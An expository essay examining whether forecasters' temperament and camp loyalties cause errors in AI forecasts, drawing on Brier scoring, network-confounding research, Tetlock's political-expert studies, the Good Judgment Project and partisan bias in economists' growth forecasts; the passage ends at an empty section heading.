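# Temperament, camp identity and errors in AI forecasts

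## What it would take to show that a disposition causes forecasting errors

Forecasters disagree about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human experts and what will happen to people once it does. Some observers attribute the disagreement to differences among the forecasters. Forecasters differ in temperament, a stable disposition such as optimism, anxiety or openness to unusual ideas that a person brings to every question. Many also belong to a camp, a group whose members share a view of AI, recognise one another and have some social or professional stake in that view. Psychologists, political scientists and economists have studied whether such dispositions and loyalties cause forecasting errors, mostly on subjects other than AI.

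In public argument, people tend to use this explanation as an accusation, saying that AI pessimists are gloomy and that AI optimists are hopeful or make money from optimism. The forum post *Paranoia, cognitive biases, and catastrophic thought patterns* argues that many people who worry about AI also worry about climate change, economic collapse and social decay, so their fear of AI may belong to a wider belief that civilisation is near its end. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, claims instead that everyone who tells the extinction story has something to sell. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the two sides, notes that accelerationists, who want faster development, also make their fortunes from AI's success. The accelerationists, in turn, describe their opponents as a well-financed doomsday "cult".

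However, a financial stake in AI is a poor predictor of whether someone's forecast will be alarming or reassuring. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls this nonsense. Both men profit from AI. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng lists several rewards for raising alarm, including attention, investors' interest and regulation that burdens competitors. He also concedes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says this is why he usually argues about policies on their merits.

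Forecasters occasionally suspect that their own temperament biases them. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, describes himself as "temperamentally upbeat" and says he is drawn to low estimates of AI risk because of the sort of person they would make him. He distrusts this pull because it would have led him to play down both World Wars. He overrode it in early 2020 when, as a teacher, he told his classes to take their belongings home every day, about a week and a half before the school closed for COVID.

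### Three claims inside one accusation

The accusation conflates three claims. The weakest, which Masley's account supports, is that a trait predicts the forecast. A stronger claim is that the trait predicts the error, so that someone who knew a forecaster's temperament could predict the direction or size of their errors. The strongest is that the trait causes the error, meaning that the same person with the same evidence and friends but a different disposition would have missed by less.

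A questionnaire is enough to show that a trait predicts forecasts or attitudes. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, a study of 543 people, linked attitudes to AI with an internal locus of control, the sense that one controls one's own life. Such a study doesn't compare people's views with how AI turns out, so it cannot show that anyone is wrong. Suppose that anxious people put the chance of some accident at 30% and calm people put it at 5%. The anxious may be too high, the calm may be too low, or both may be wrong in the same direction. Researchers can show error only with resolved questions, meaning those whose answers are known.

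Researchers also need a good number of forecasts. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) says that it is difficult, and arguably impossible, to tell a systematic lean from random error in a forecast of one event. It adds that people readily explain a lean by character flaws such as hubris or rigidity, but have no similar explanation for random error. If a well-known pessimist gives a new technology a 20% chance of success and it succeeds, people will blame the forecaster's pessimism. But events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so a single miss is not evidence of pessimism unless other forecasts err in the same direction.

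### Speed forecasts and outcome forecasts

The word "optimist" is also ambiguous, because it can describe someone's speed forecast (how fast AI will advance) or outcome forecast (whether the results will be good or bad). PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* defines AI optimism as the view that AI will largely benefit humanity. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies the word to researchers who expect human-level AI soon. The West Coast Stat Views blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) holds that techno-optimists are optimistic about the speed and size of change, whether wonderful or catastrophic, and treats the people who fear disaster as an offshoot of the same movement.

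A forecast can be very bullish about AI technology and alarmed about its outcomes. One example is the scenario "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025 with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander among its co-authors. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of such forecasts, retells one of its endings, in which an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone in mid-2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander puts the probability of human extinction through AI at between one in five and one in three. Messer also expects a transformation, the most magical age in history. Whether a count of "optimists" includes Alexander depends on whether it concerns technology or outcomes.

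In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) also mixes the question of how fast AI will progress with the question of whether it is dangerous. He says that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted that AI systems would keep getting more intelligent. Pinker could have been wrong each time and still be right that AI will not exterminate anyone, although those mistakes would undermine any argument for safety that depends on slow progress.

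If one disposition governed forecasts of both AI's speed and its danger, people's answers on the two should correlate. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger 2022) proposes a similar test. People answer several questions that all bear on disaster but have no obvious connection with one another, such as how soon human-level AI will arrive, how hard it is to teach a machine values, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. If all the answers correlate, people are probably expressing a general sense of doom instead of working through each question. Heninger spot-checked three pairs of questions in a survey of machine-learning researchers, and none looked correlated. One pair compared the probability of extinction through loss of control with the probability of human-level AI within ten years. The respondents were not AI safety specialists, and Heninger suspects the pattern is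 more common among specialists. The check is weak evidence that a researcher's speed forecast is a poor proxy for the same person's fears.

The distinction also limits which forecasts can be scored. Questions about speed resolve within months or years. An extinction probability without a date, such as Alexander's, can never resolve in the sceptic's favour, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Any test of how temperament relates to accuracy in AI forecasts will therefore rely heavily on questions about speed, and those findings do not automatically apply to forecasts of catastrophe.

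### Measuring a lean and measuring accuracy

Meteorologists were the first to face the problem of scoring probability forecasts, and Brier (1950) introduced what is now the standard measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It assigns 1 to an event that happens and 0 to one that does not, then averages the squared difference between that number and the stated probability over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

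Suppose five of ten events happen. One person gives every event a 70% chance, and another gives every event a 30% chance. The first person's squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each event that happens and 0.7² = 0.49 for each that does not, which averages 0.29. The second person's two errors are reversed, so they also average 0.29. A constant forecast of 50% would have averaged 0.25.

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives a formula that shows where these numbers come from. If a forecaster always states the probability c, and the events happen with frequency d, then

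Brier score = d(1 − d) + (c − d)².

Here the first term is 0.25, which depends on the events and not on the forecaster. The second is 0.2² = 0.04 for both people, because squaring removes the sign. The signed gap c − d is the directional error, which is +20 percentage points for one person and −20 for the other. In this example temperament determines the forecast and the direction of the error, but it gives neither person a better score. The meaning of the sign also depends on the question. A lean of +20 points is enthusiasm if the events are technical breakthroughs and gloom if they are accidents.

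Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Yates separates two senses of it. A weather forecaster is calibrated "in the small" if rain falls on 60% of the days that carry a 60% forecast, on 30% of the days that carry a 30% forecast, and so on. Calibration "in the large" requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency, and directional error is the gap between the two. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. The person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated in both senses but cannot tell one event from another. A forecaster can also have a large directional error and still be good at telling events apart. Someone who says 90% for the five events that happen and 50% for the five that do not has an average forecast of 70%, so the directional error is again +20 points, but their Brier score is 0.13, much better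 than everyone else's.

A lean also doesn't have to come from temperament. Yates observes that a large gap between someone's average forecast and how often the events happen may reflect poor knowledge of how common such events are, or merely a response bias, which is a habit in how the person uses the scale. A lean is also the easiest kind of error to correct. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of analysts who estimate company earnings, found widespread individual bias and describes this as surprising, since anyone can observe a steady bias and subtract it. The simplest correction methods do this. For example, taking 20 points off every forecast by the person who says 70% lowers the score from 0.29 to 0.25.

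Satopää and colleagues divide error more finely. In their model, an event happens when the sum of all the signals that bear on it is above zero. This sum is hidden, and the forecaster forms a reading of it. Bias is the difference between the average reading and the average true value. Information is the covariance between the reading and the true value, or how far the reading moves with the truth. Noise is the variance of the reading minus that covariance.

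They illustrate bias, information and noise by asking forecasters for the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Someone who knows only that the coin is fair should say 25%. Someone who wrongly believes that it lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who has seen the first toss will say 0% or 50%, which is information. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also say 0% or 50%, which is noise. The last two can be told apart only by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes, which gives an average Brier score of 0.125 for the informed forecaster and 0.25 for the mistaken one.

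Similar overall scores can reflect different mixtures of bias, information and noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that language models trained to forecast under different reward formulas made comparable gains in Brier score through different combinations of the three. Among people, noise may matter most. Satopää and colleagues analysed training, teamwork and talent tracking in four years of geopolitical tournaments funded by the US intelligence community. Talent tracking was used to identify superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions). All three practices improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even when the training was designed to remove bias. If forecasts about AI resemble geopolitical ones in this respect, a theory based on optimistic and pessimistic temperaments addresses the smaller part of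 the error.

Scores are also misleading when people answer different questions, as members of rival camps often do. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. The first looks better, but only 10% of that doctor's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's, and rare conditions are easier to score well on. Subtracting d(1 − d), where d is the share of patients with the disease, leaves 0.04 for the first doctor and −0.0175 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

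### Selection and influence

Even a solid correlation between camp and error would not establish the cause. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the parent's question of whether a child would jump off a bridge because a friend did. If Ian jumps after his friend Joey, Joey's example may have inspired him, which is influence. The two may instead have become friends because both love thrills, which is selection. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them, which gives each a good reason to jump.

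Selection and influence plausibly both shape AI camps. AI Impacts argues that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, and found that the median researcher on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI of roughly human breadth) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. The sample was small, with 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers since 2000, and AI Impacts grants that expertise could explain the gap. As evidence of influence, Ng says he has seen people start with mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist, partly to stay consistent with what they had already said. The forum post *Some reasons to not say "Doomer"* adds that people's beliefs resemble those of the people around them, and that labeling a group with similar beliefs turns it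 into a tribe.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that when some relevant traits are hidden, observation alone cannot in general distinguish friends influencing each other from similar people becoming friends. A friendship is evidence that two people share a hidden trait. Because that trait also shapes their later opinions, one friend's past opinion will predict the other's future opinion even if neither ever persuaded the other.

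Their simulation is even more relevant to temperament. Each simulated person has a fixed trait of type 0 or type 1, and mostly has friends of the same type. Coin flips set everyone's initial opinion, so trait and opinion start out unrelated. At each step, one randomly chosen person almost always copies a random friend's opinion, and very rarely adopts the opposite one. After a few hundred steps the trait predicts the opinion, although it has no effect on anyone's choice. Within a single run, the association became statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. In a network where friendships did not depend on the trait, the association stayed much weaker.

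A survey might find that anxious people are more likely to believe catastrophe is imminent simply because anxious people know one another and the belief happened to spread among them. If the belief is false, anxiety will also predict error. To show that a trait causes errors, researchers would have to measure the traits that draw people into a camp, preferably before they join, or run experiments that randomly vary the social influence on them.

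### Shared information

The problem in the collapsing bridge example also arises in forecasting. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with social ties tend to share outside exposures, which can produce similar results even if they don't influence each other. Members of an AI camp read the same papers and use the same tools, so their agreement may come from evidence that outsiders lack rather than from loyalty. As the coin example shows, two groups can give very different probabilities even when neither is biased.

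*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper treats this as a sign that gaps in knowledge shape people's estimates of risk. That may well be right, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about safety, and most of what they read is by others who worry. To tell whether this reading informs or indoctrinates them, we would need to know whether it improves their forecasts, which a survey of current opinion can't show.

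### Outcomes that arrive together

Resolved questions bring a further difficulty, because many AI questions depend on the same underlying progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks (standard tests) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with medians of 0.79 within the same category and 0.68 across categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Part of this reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests that span long periods. These figures describe how models rank and are not correlations between forecasting questions. Still, a general advance that raises one score will probably raise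 many, and will resolve many questions about them in the same direction.

If the ten events instead all depend on a single advance that has a 50% chance of happening, then either all ten happen or none does.

| Events that happen | Always 70%: Brier score | Always 70%: directional error | Always 30%: Brier score | Always 30%: directional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.29 | +20 points | 0.29 | −20 points |
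| 10 of 10 | 0.09 | −30 points | 0.49 | −70 points |
| 0 of 10 | 0.49 | +70 points | 0.09 | +30 points |

Neither person knows more than the other, and over many repetitions both would average 0.29. But we observe only one occasion, and on that occasion one of them looks much more accurate than the other. The directional error can also mislead, because if the advance comes, even the enthusiast appears to have been too cautious.

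Milder correlation causes much the same problem. When n questions are equally likely to resolve yes and every pair has correlation r, the share that resolves yes is as uncertain as it would be for n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. For ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Recruiting more forecasters from the same camp does not help, because the same advance would raise or lower all their scores. A comparison of camps becomes informative only as it covers separate surprises, including some years when AI moved faster than most people expected and some when it moved more slowly.

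## Political experts scored over two decades

Comparing dispositions fairly requires many separate surprises, and international politics produced them from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. During those years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts questions such as whether Mikhail Gorbachev would fall to a coup, whether apartheid would end without violence, and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports how accurate their forecasts were and whether accuracy was related to characteristics such as their politics and their general hopefulness about humanity.

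Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put the total at 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Other accounts give about 28,000. A typical question called for three probabilities, so the larger figure probably counts each probability and the smaller one counts each answered question.

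According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. The main questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead, and experts answered some in their own field and some outside it. Tetlock scored their calibration and their discrimination, which is how well they separated the things that happened from the things that didn't.

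On average, the experts barely beat what Tetlock nicknamed the chimp, a strategy that gives all three outcomes an equal chance, and they lost to simple rules that project the recent past forward. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) objected that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would consider dumb, so the results cover only matters on which experts have no solid consensus. This is a good defence of expertise in general, but it matters less for the study of temperament and camps, because people rarely blame temperament for a view that the whole field shares.

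### Boomsters and doomsters

Tetlock first looked for differences in the experts' backgrounds. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information did not predict accuracy. Better-known experts tended to be slightly less accurate.

Tetlock then tested whether the experts' beliefs predicted their accuracy. Their position between left and right made no significant difference, and neither did their position between idealism and realism, the view that power decides international affairs. A third scale ran from "boomsters", who had faith in human potential, to "doomsters", who feared that humanity was reaching its limits. Of everything Tetlock measured, this scale comes closest to the hopeful and gloomy temperaments that people invoke in arguments about AI. It was a weak but statistically significant predictor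 of accuracy.

Overcoming Bias does not report which end of the scale did better, but distance from the middle may have mattered more. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that moderates beat extremists on all three scales. The most optimistic experts gave too much probability to change for the better, and the most pessimistic gave too much to change for the worse, much like the forecasters who always say 70% or always say 30%. At the extremes, outlook predicted the direction of a person's errors but little about their size.

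Tetlock's null result on left and right is evidence against a strong effect of ideology, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If each of the 284 experts counts as one observation, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Style of thought was the best predictor of accuracy. Tetlock classed experts as hedgehogs or foxes, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had borrowed them from a line of ancient Greek verse saying that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. A hedgehog applies one theory to every new case. A fox draws on several traditions, accepts that they conflict, and distrusts grand explanations. Most people fall somewhere between the two.

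Overcoming Bias gives the results on a composite measure, where higher is better and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Equal chances for every outcome ("chimp") | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0.000 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Simple extrapolation, two versions | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.070 |

Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing and foxes did better, but simple mechanical rules outperformed both. The best foxes' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs' for less than 7%, and the statistical models' for 47%.

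Hedgehogs come from different camps. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that a hedgehog may be a libertarian, a socialist, an environmental doomster or a boomster, but that each is confident in one big idea. Since their big ideas differ, their mistakes partly cancel when their forecasts are averaged. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that the mean of the hedgehogs' forecasts differed little from that of the foxes. Collins adds that the average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the average fox forecast beat only about 70% of individual foxes. If all the hedgehogs belonged to one camp, their mistakes would not cancel, and the camp's average forecast would be as lopsided as its members' forecasts.

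However, hedgehogs as a group overestimated the chance of change of any kind, and by more than foxes did. LeCompte attributes their poor scores to this. Optimistic hedgehogs would have overestimated the chance of improvement and pessimistic ones the chance of decline, so both would have underestimated the chance that the status quo would continue.

### Extreme views and specialist knowledge

Among the hedgehogs in Tetlock's sample, extremists forecast far worse than moderates. Among the foxes, who kept checking their views against other ideas, extremists and moderates scored about the same, and LeCompte reports a slight advantage for the extremists. The label "extremist" alone is therefore a weaker predictor of accuracy than it seems.

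Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. Hedgehog specialists were especially weak on long-range questions. These opposite effects of specialist knowledge help explain why expertise seemed almost worthless on average. LeCompte suggests in a review that hedgehogs become less flexible as they learn more. Specialists have more material to defend a favourite theory, and more reason to defend it, than outsiders do.

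If AI forecasters follow a similar pattern, deep knowledge would improve the forecasts of people who use many models of AI progress and worsen those of people who use only one, whatever their camp. Neither "AI experts are biased" nor "AI experts know best" would then be right as a general rule. Tetlock's data can't show whether the pattern holds for AI, because none of his experts were forecasting it.

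### What experts did when they were wrong

Tetlock went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and asked them to account for it. LeCompte lists seven "belief-system defences" that they used:

- The test was unfair, because the conditions behind the forecast never came about.
- A shock from outside, which nobody could have foreseen, changed the result.
- The forecast was almost right.
- The forecast was right and just off on timing.
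- Politics is hopelessly unpredictable.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was bad luck.

The book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, illustrates several of them with supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up, some supporters asked for patience, saying the weapons would still be found. Others conceded that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but said it was more prudent to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

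Any of these defences may be true in a given case, but people use them selectively, which makes them suspect. Collins notes that experts often claimed a near miss for themselves, while almost none made the same allowance for rivals who had predicted something that didn't happen. Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to allow for difficult questions, disputed outcomes, near misses and errors on the side of caution, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

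He measured the reluctance to change one's mind more directly by treating forecasts as bets between theories. Before anyone knew the outcome, experts stated how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely the event was if that view was right and if a rival view was right. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, then determines how much the outcome should change their confidence.

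Suppose that an expert is 70% sure of a theory. A coup has an 80% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if the rival theory is right. If no coup happens, the expert's confidence should become

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.4,

which is a fall of 30 points. Tetlock found that after a failed forecast foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs moved 19%. In this example a fox would drop by about 18 points and a hedgehog by about 6. After a successful forecast, foxes moved 60% of the distance and hedgehogs 80%. Foxes were sluggish in both directions, whereas hedgehogs learned mainly from success. Some hedgehogs even became more confident after they were wrong.

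The imbalance adds up over successive predictions. If the same expert sees one prediction of this kind succeed and the next one fail, Bayes' theorem would leave the expert 64% sure of the theory, a little less than at the start, because the failure is stronger evidence than the success. Updating at the foxes' rates also leads to about 64%. Updating at the hedgehogs' rates leads to about 78%, so the expert becomes more confident even though the evidence on balance counted against the theory. Two hedgehogs with rival theories could therefore both become more confident after seeing the same events.

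Faulty memory made this worse, because an expert who remembers a failed forecast as a good one sees no reason to revise anything. Many experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and hedgehogs did so more than foxes.

### Whether "hedgehog" is another word for overconfident

A sceptic could call the main finding circular. If Tetlock picked out the most confident people as hedgehogs and then used a score that penalises overconfidence, their poor results would be unsurprising. Tschoegl and Armstrong describe hedgehogs as people who tend to be confident that their view of the world is right. Tetlock's experts were overconfident in general. He told Knowledge at Wharton that things they were 90% sure of happened only about 70% of the time. Hedgehogs also gave more forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, and LeCompte reports that they were wrong more often than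 right when they were boldest.

The scores for discrimination answer part of this. Foxes beat hedgehogs on discrimination as well as on calibration, and plain overconfidence should damage only calibration. A later paper, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, gives a standard formula for discrimination, which it calls resolution:

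resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)².

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number that carry the k-th probability on the scale, oₖ is the share of those that came true, and o is the share of all forecasts that came true. The formula does not include the stated probability, so someone who says 90% whenever 70% would be correct gets the same resolution as if they had said 70%. The hedgehogs therefore probably scored worse partly because they were worse at telling which events were likely, and not only because they used high numbers. Using high numbers can still lower resolution somewhat, because a person who rounds both 80% and 95% up to 100% merges two useful groups.

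It seems best to treat the hedgehog style as the set of habits that produces overconfidence (one theory, few counterarguments, little updating after failure) rather than as a separate cause of error. If the mean of the hedgehogs' forecasts is about as accurate as the mean of the foxes', the hedgehogs as a group had plenty of relevant knowledge. Each of them lost accuracy by pushing a favourite theory too far, which is a fair description of overconfidence. Tetlock observed these styles but did not assign them, so some other difference between the groups could explain both the style and the scores.

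Defenders of hedgehogs have argued that average accuracy is the wrong standard. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner answer the economist John Cochrane, who suggested that hedgehogs are better at conditional forecasts, such as "if the government adopts this policy, that will follow". They doubt it, but concede that such forecasts are hard to test, because a forecaster can always say that the government did not adopt quite the right policy. They find more merit in the idea that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of spectacular hits. Hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms, and whether the hits justify it depends on one's values. Somebody who fears a catastrophe may have good reason to accept many false alarms for one timely warning, but that does not make the stated probabilities accurate.

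### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a much larger forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says five teams and a control group took part. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied the project's first two years, when 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. The volunteers took psychological and knowledge tests before each season, so their later successes could not have influenced their answers. Because the volunteers chose which questions to forecast, the researchers standardised Brier scores within each question so that nobody would look skilled just by picking easy ones.

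Forecasting skill was stable. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. At the end of the first year, the project moved its top 2% of forecasters into five elite teams. It selected these original superforecasters by their scores, regardless of their outlook or theories.

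The table gives the correlation of each measure with a forecaster's Brier score, so a negative correlation means that the measure goes with accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | −0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Need for closure (dislike of open questions) | 0.03, not significant |
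| Self-rating as a hedgehog | 0.09, not significant |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |

Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring what one already believes. It is close to what Tetlock admired in foxes, but its squared correlation with accuracy accounts for only about 1% of the variation, compared with about 5% for intelligence. When Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness no longer significantly predicted accuracy, although it made a small but significant contribution in a fuller model. The volunteers averaged 5.91 out of 7 on the scale, so the sample contained few closed-minded people, and the correlation might well be larger in a group whose open-mindedness varied more.

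The weak result for hedgehogs also deserves some caution. It matches the direction of the finding in Tetlock's book, but it rests on one question that asked people to classify themselves, and people who have never been told the difference between hedgehogs and foxes may not judge it well. Still, the trait separated experts much less clearly in the second study than in the first.

Forecasters' behavior mattered more than their personal traits. Those who frequently revised their forecasts were the most accurate by a wide margin. Part of this advantage came from timing, since later forecasts could draw on later news, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers scored only first forecasts. Intelligence also mattered less with practice. The correlation for one intelligence test weakened from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50.

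Mellers and colleagues report no measure of political leaning, optimism or anxiety. The Good Judgment Project therefore provides evidence about open and closed minds but does not test Tetlock's earlier findings about left and right or about boomsters and doomsters.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

Questions in the tournament stayed open for 109 days on average, and the volunteers received updated scores whenever one closed. Even the experts in Tetlock's book mostly forecast no more than five years ahead. A person who predicts the effects of AI in 2045 gets no such feedback, and the news in the meantime can often be interpreted in conflicting ways. Frequent updating, the best predictor of accuracy in the tournament, can help only when the news contains evidence about the answer.

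The penalty for predicting change may not carry over to AI either. In Tetlock's data, foxes gained from expecting things to stay roughly as they were. But AI has recently been changing rapidly, so forecasters who extrapolate the trend will disagree sharply with those who expect the status quo, though both might think of themselves as cautious. A fox's edge on questions about the speed of AI would depend on which of these approaches the fox took.

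Open-mindedness can lead experts to give detailed scenarios too much weight. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then asked them to estimate the probabilities of many separate paths to a breakup or to continued unity. Collins reports that probabilities that should have added up to 1 added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. After the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes' accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level. The foxes had overrated each vivid path because they found it plausible, while the hedgehogs had dismissed the paths that did not suit them. AI forecasting often uses detailed scenarios, and readers who are open to unusual ideas may make the foxes' mistake with one like "AI 2027".

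Tetlock and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a long-range test. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups, of 13 and 34 people, to forecast the spread of nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that make their own field important, which is also a common charge against people who work on AI risk. The nuclear specialists did overestimate the spread of weapons, but by less than the non-specialists. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists had no advantage on borders, and both groups tended to underestimate change.

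The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, and here a general outlook did matter. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave war a much higher probability than people who thought it was robust, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.77 depending on the forecast horizon. But views on deterrence did not correlate with forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread. Heninger found a similar disconnect among machine-learning researchers.

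No nuclear war took place in the 25 years to 2022, so the people who trusted deterrence earned better scores. Nuclear specialists, who thought war less likely than non-specialists did, had an average Brier score of 0.01 on these questions, against 0.06 for non-specialists (lower is better). This ranking depends on a single outcome. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the non-specialists 0.73.

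## Economic forecasters and credit analysts with a party affiliation

Tetlock compared different people, but US elections let researchers compare the same forecasters before and after the presidency changes parties. Economists who support the winning party then have more reason to hope for a boom, and those who support the losing party have less, but their personalities, training and skill stay the same. A Republican economist whose optimism comes only from temperament will forecast high growth under every president, whereas one whose loyalties affect her judgement will raise her forecasts when a Republican takes office and lower them when a Democrat does.

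### Growth forecasts under presidents of both parties

*Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) makes this comparison using The Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. The survey covers economists at banks, consulting firms and universities and, unlike most such surveys, names them. The researchers looked for those names in records of political donations, voter registration and partisan jobs. Lakdawala writes that they identified the party of 122 of the more than 300 economists.

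The most detailed figures come from slides for a July 2023 conference by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), which cover forecasts from 1986 to 2023 by 111 economists (55 Democrats and 56 Republicans). The table gives their average forecasts of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) two quarters ahead.

| President | Democratic economists | Republican economists | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
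| Democrat | 2.60% | 2.64% | 0.04 |
| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% | 0.44 |

The gap was therefore 0.40 percentage points wider under Republican presidents. But the survey's membership changed over the years, so part of this could reflect who happened to take part under which president. To remove that possibility, the researchers also estimated

forecast = γⱼ + γₜ + β(Democratic economist × Democratic president) + error.

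Here γⱼ is the usual level of economist j's forecasts, which absorbs an optimistic or pessimistic temperament, and γₜ is the common level in month t, which absorbs news that everyone had seen. Economists call such terms fixed effects. β is how much Democrats' forecasts rise relative to Republicans' when a Democrat is president. The estimate was 0.45 points, with a standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) of 0.10, and it stayed between 0.37 and 0.50 when the researchers left out presidents in turn. In the 2025 version, the gap is 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is 10–15% of average growth, according to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025).

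The timing also suggests that the gap depends on which party holds the presidency. In a February 2023 draft with a smaller sample, Kay and colleagues tracked the two groups month by month around two elections. They found no significant gap in the six months before Donald Trump's victory in 2016, but nine months after it the Democrats' forecasts had fallen by about 0.5 points relative to the Republicans'. After Barack Obama's victory in 2008, the Democrats' forecasts rose by about 0.7 points relative to the Republicans', although that estimate was noisier and only marginally significant.

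Kay and colleagues attribute the gap to Republicans becoming more optimistic under their own presidents, since the two groups agree under Democratic ones. The averages fit another explanation equally well. Republican economists could always be 0.24 points more optimistic than Democratic ones, with each group adding 0.1 points under its own party's president and subtracting 0.1 under the other's. The gap would then be 0.04 points under Democratic presidents and 0.44 under Republican ones, as in the table. The averages would also match if the general outlook was somewhat brighter under Republican presidents. Without a neutral group for comparison, the data show how much the gap changes with the president's party, but not which group's forecasts changed.

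### What the optimism cost

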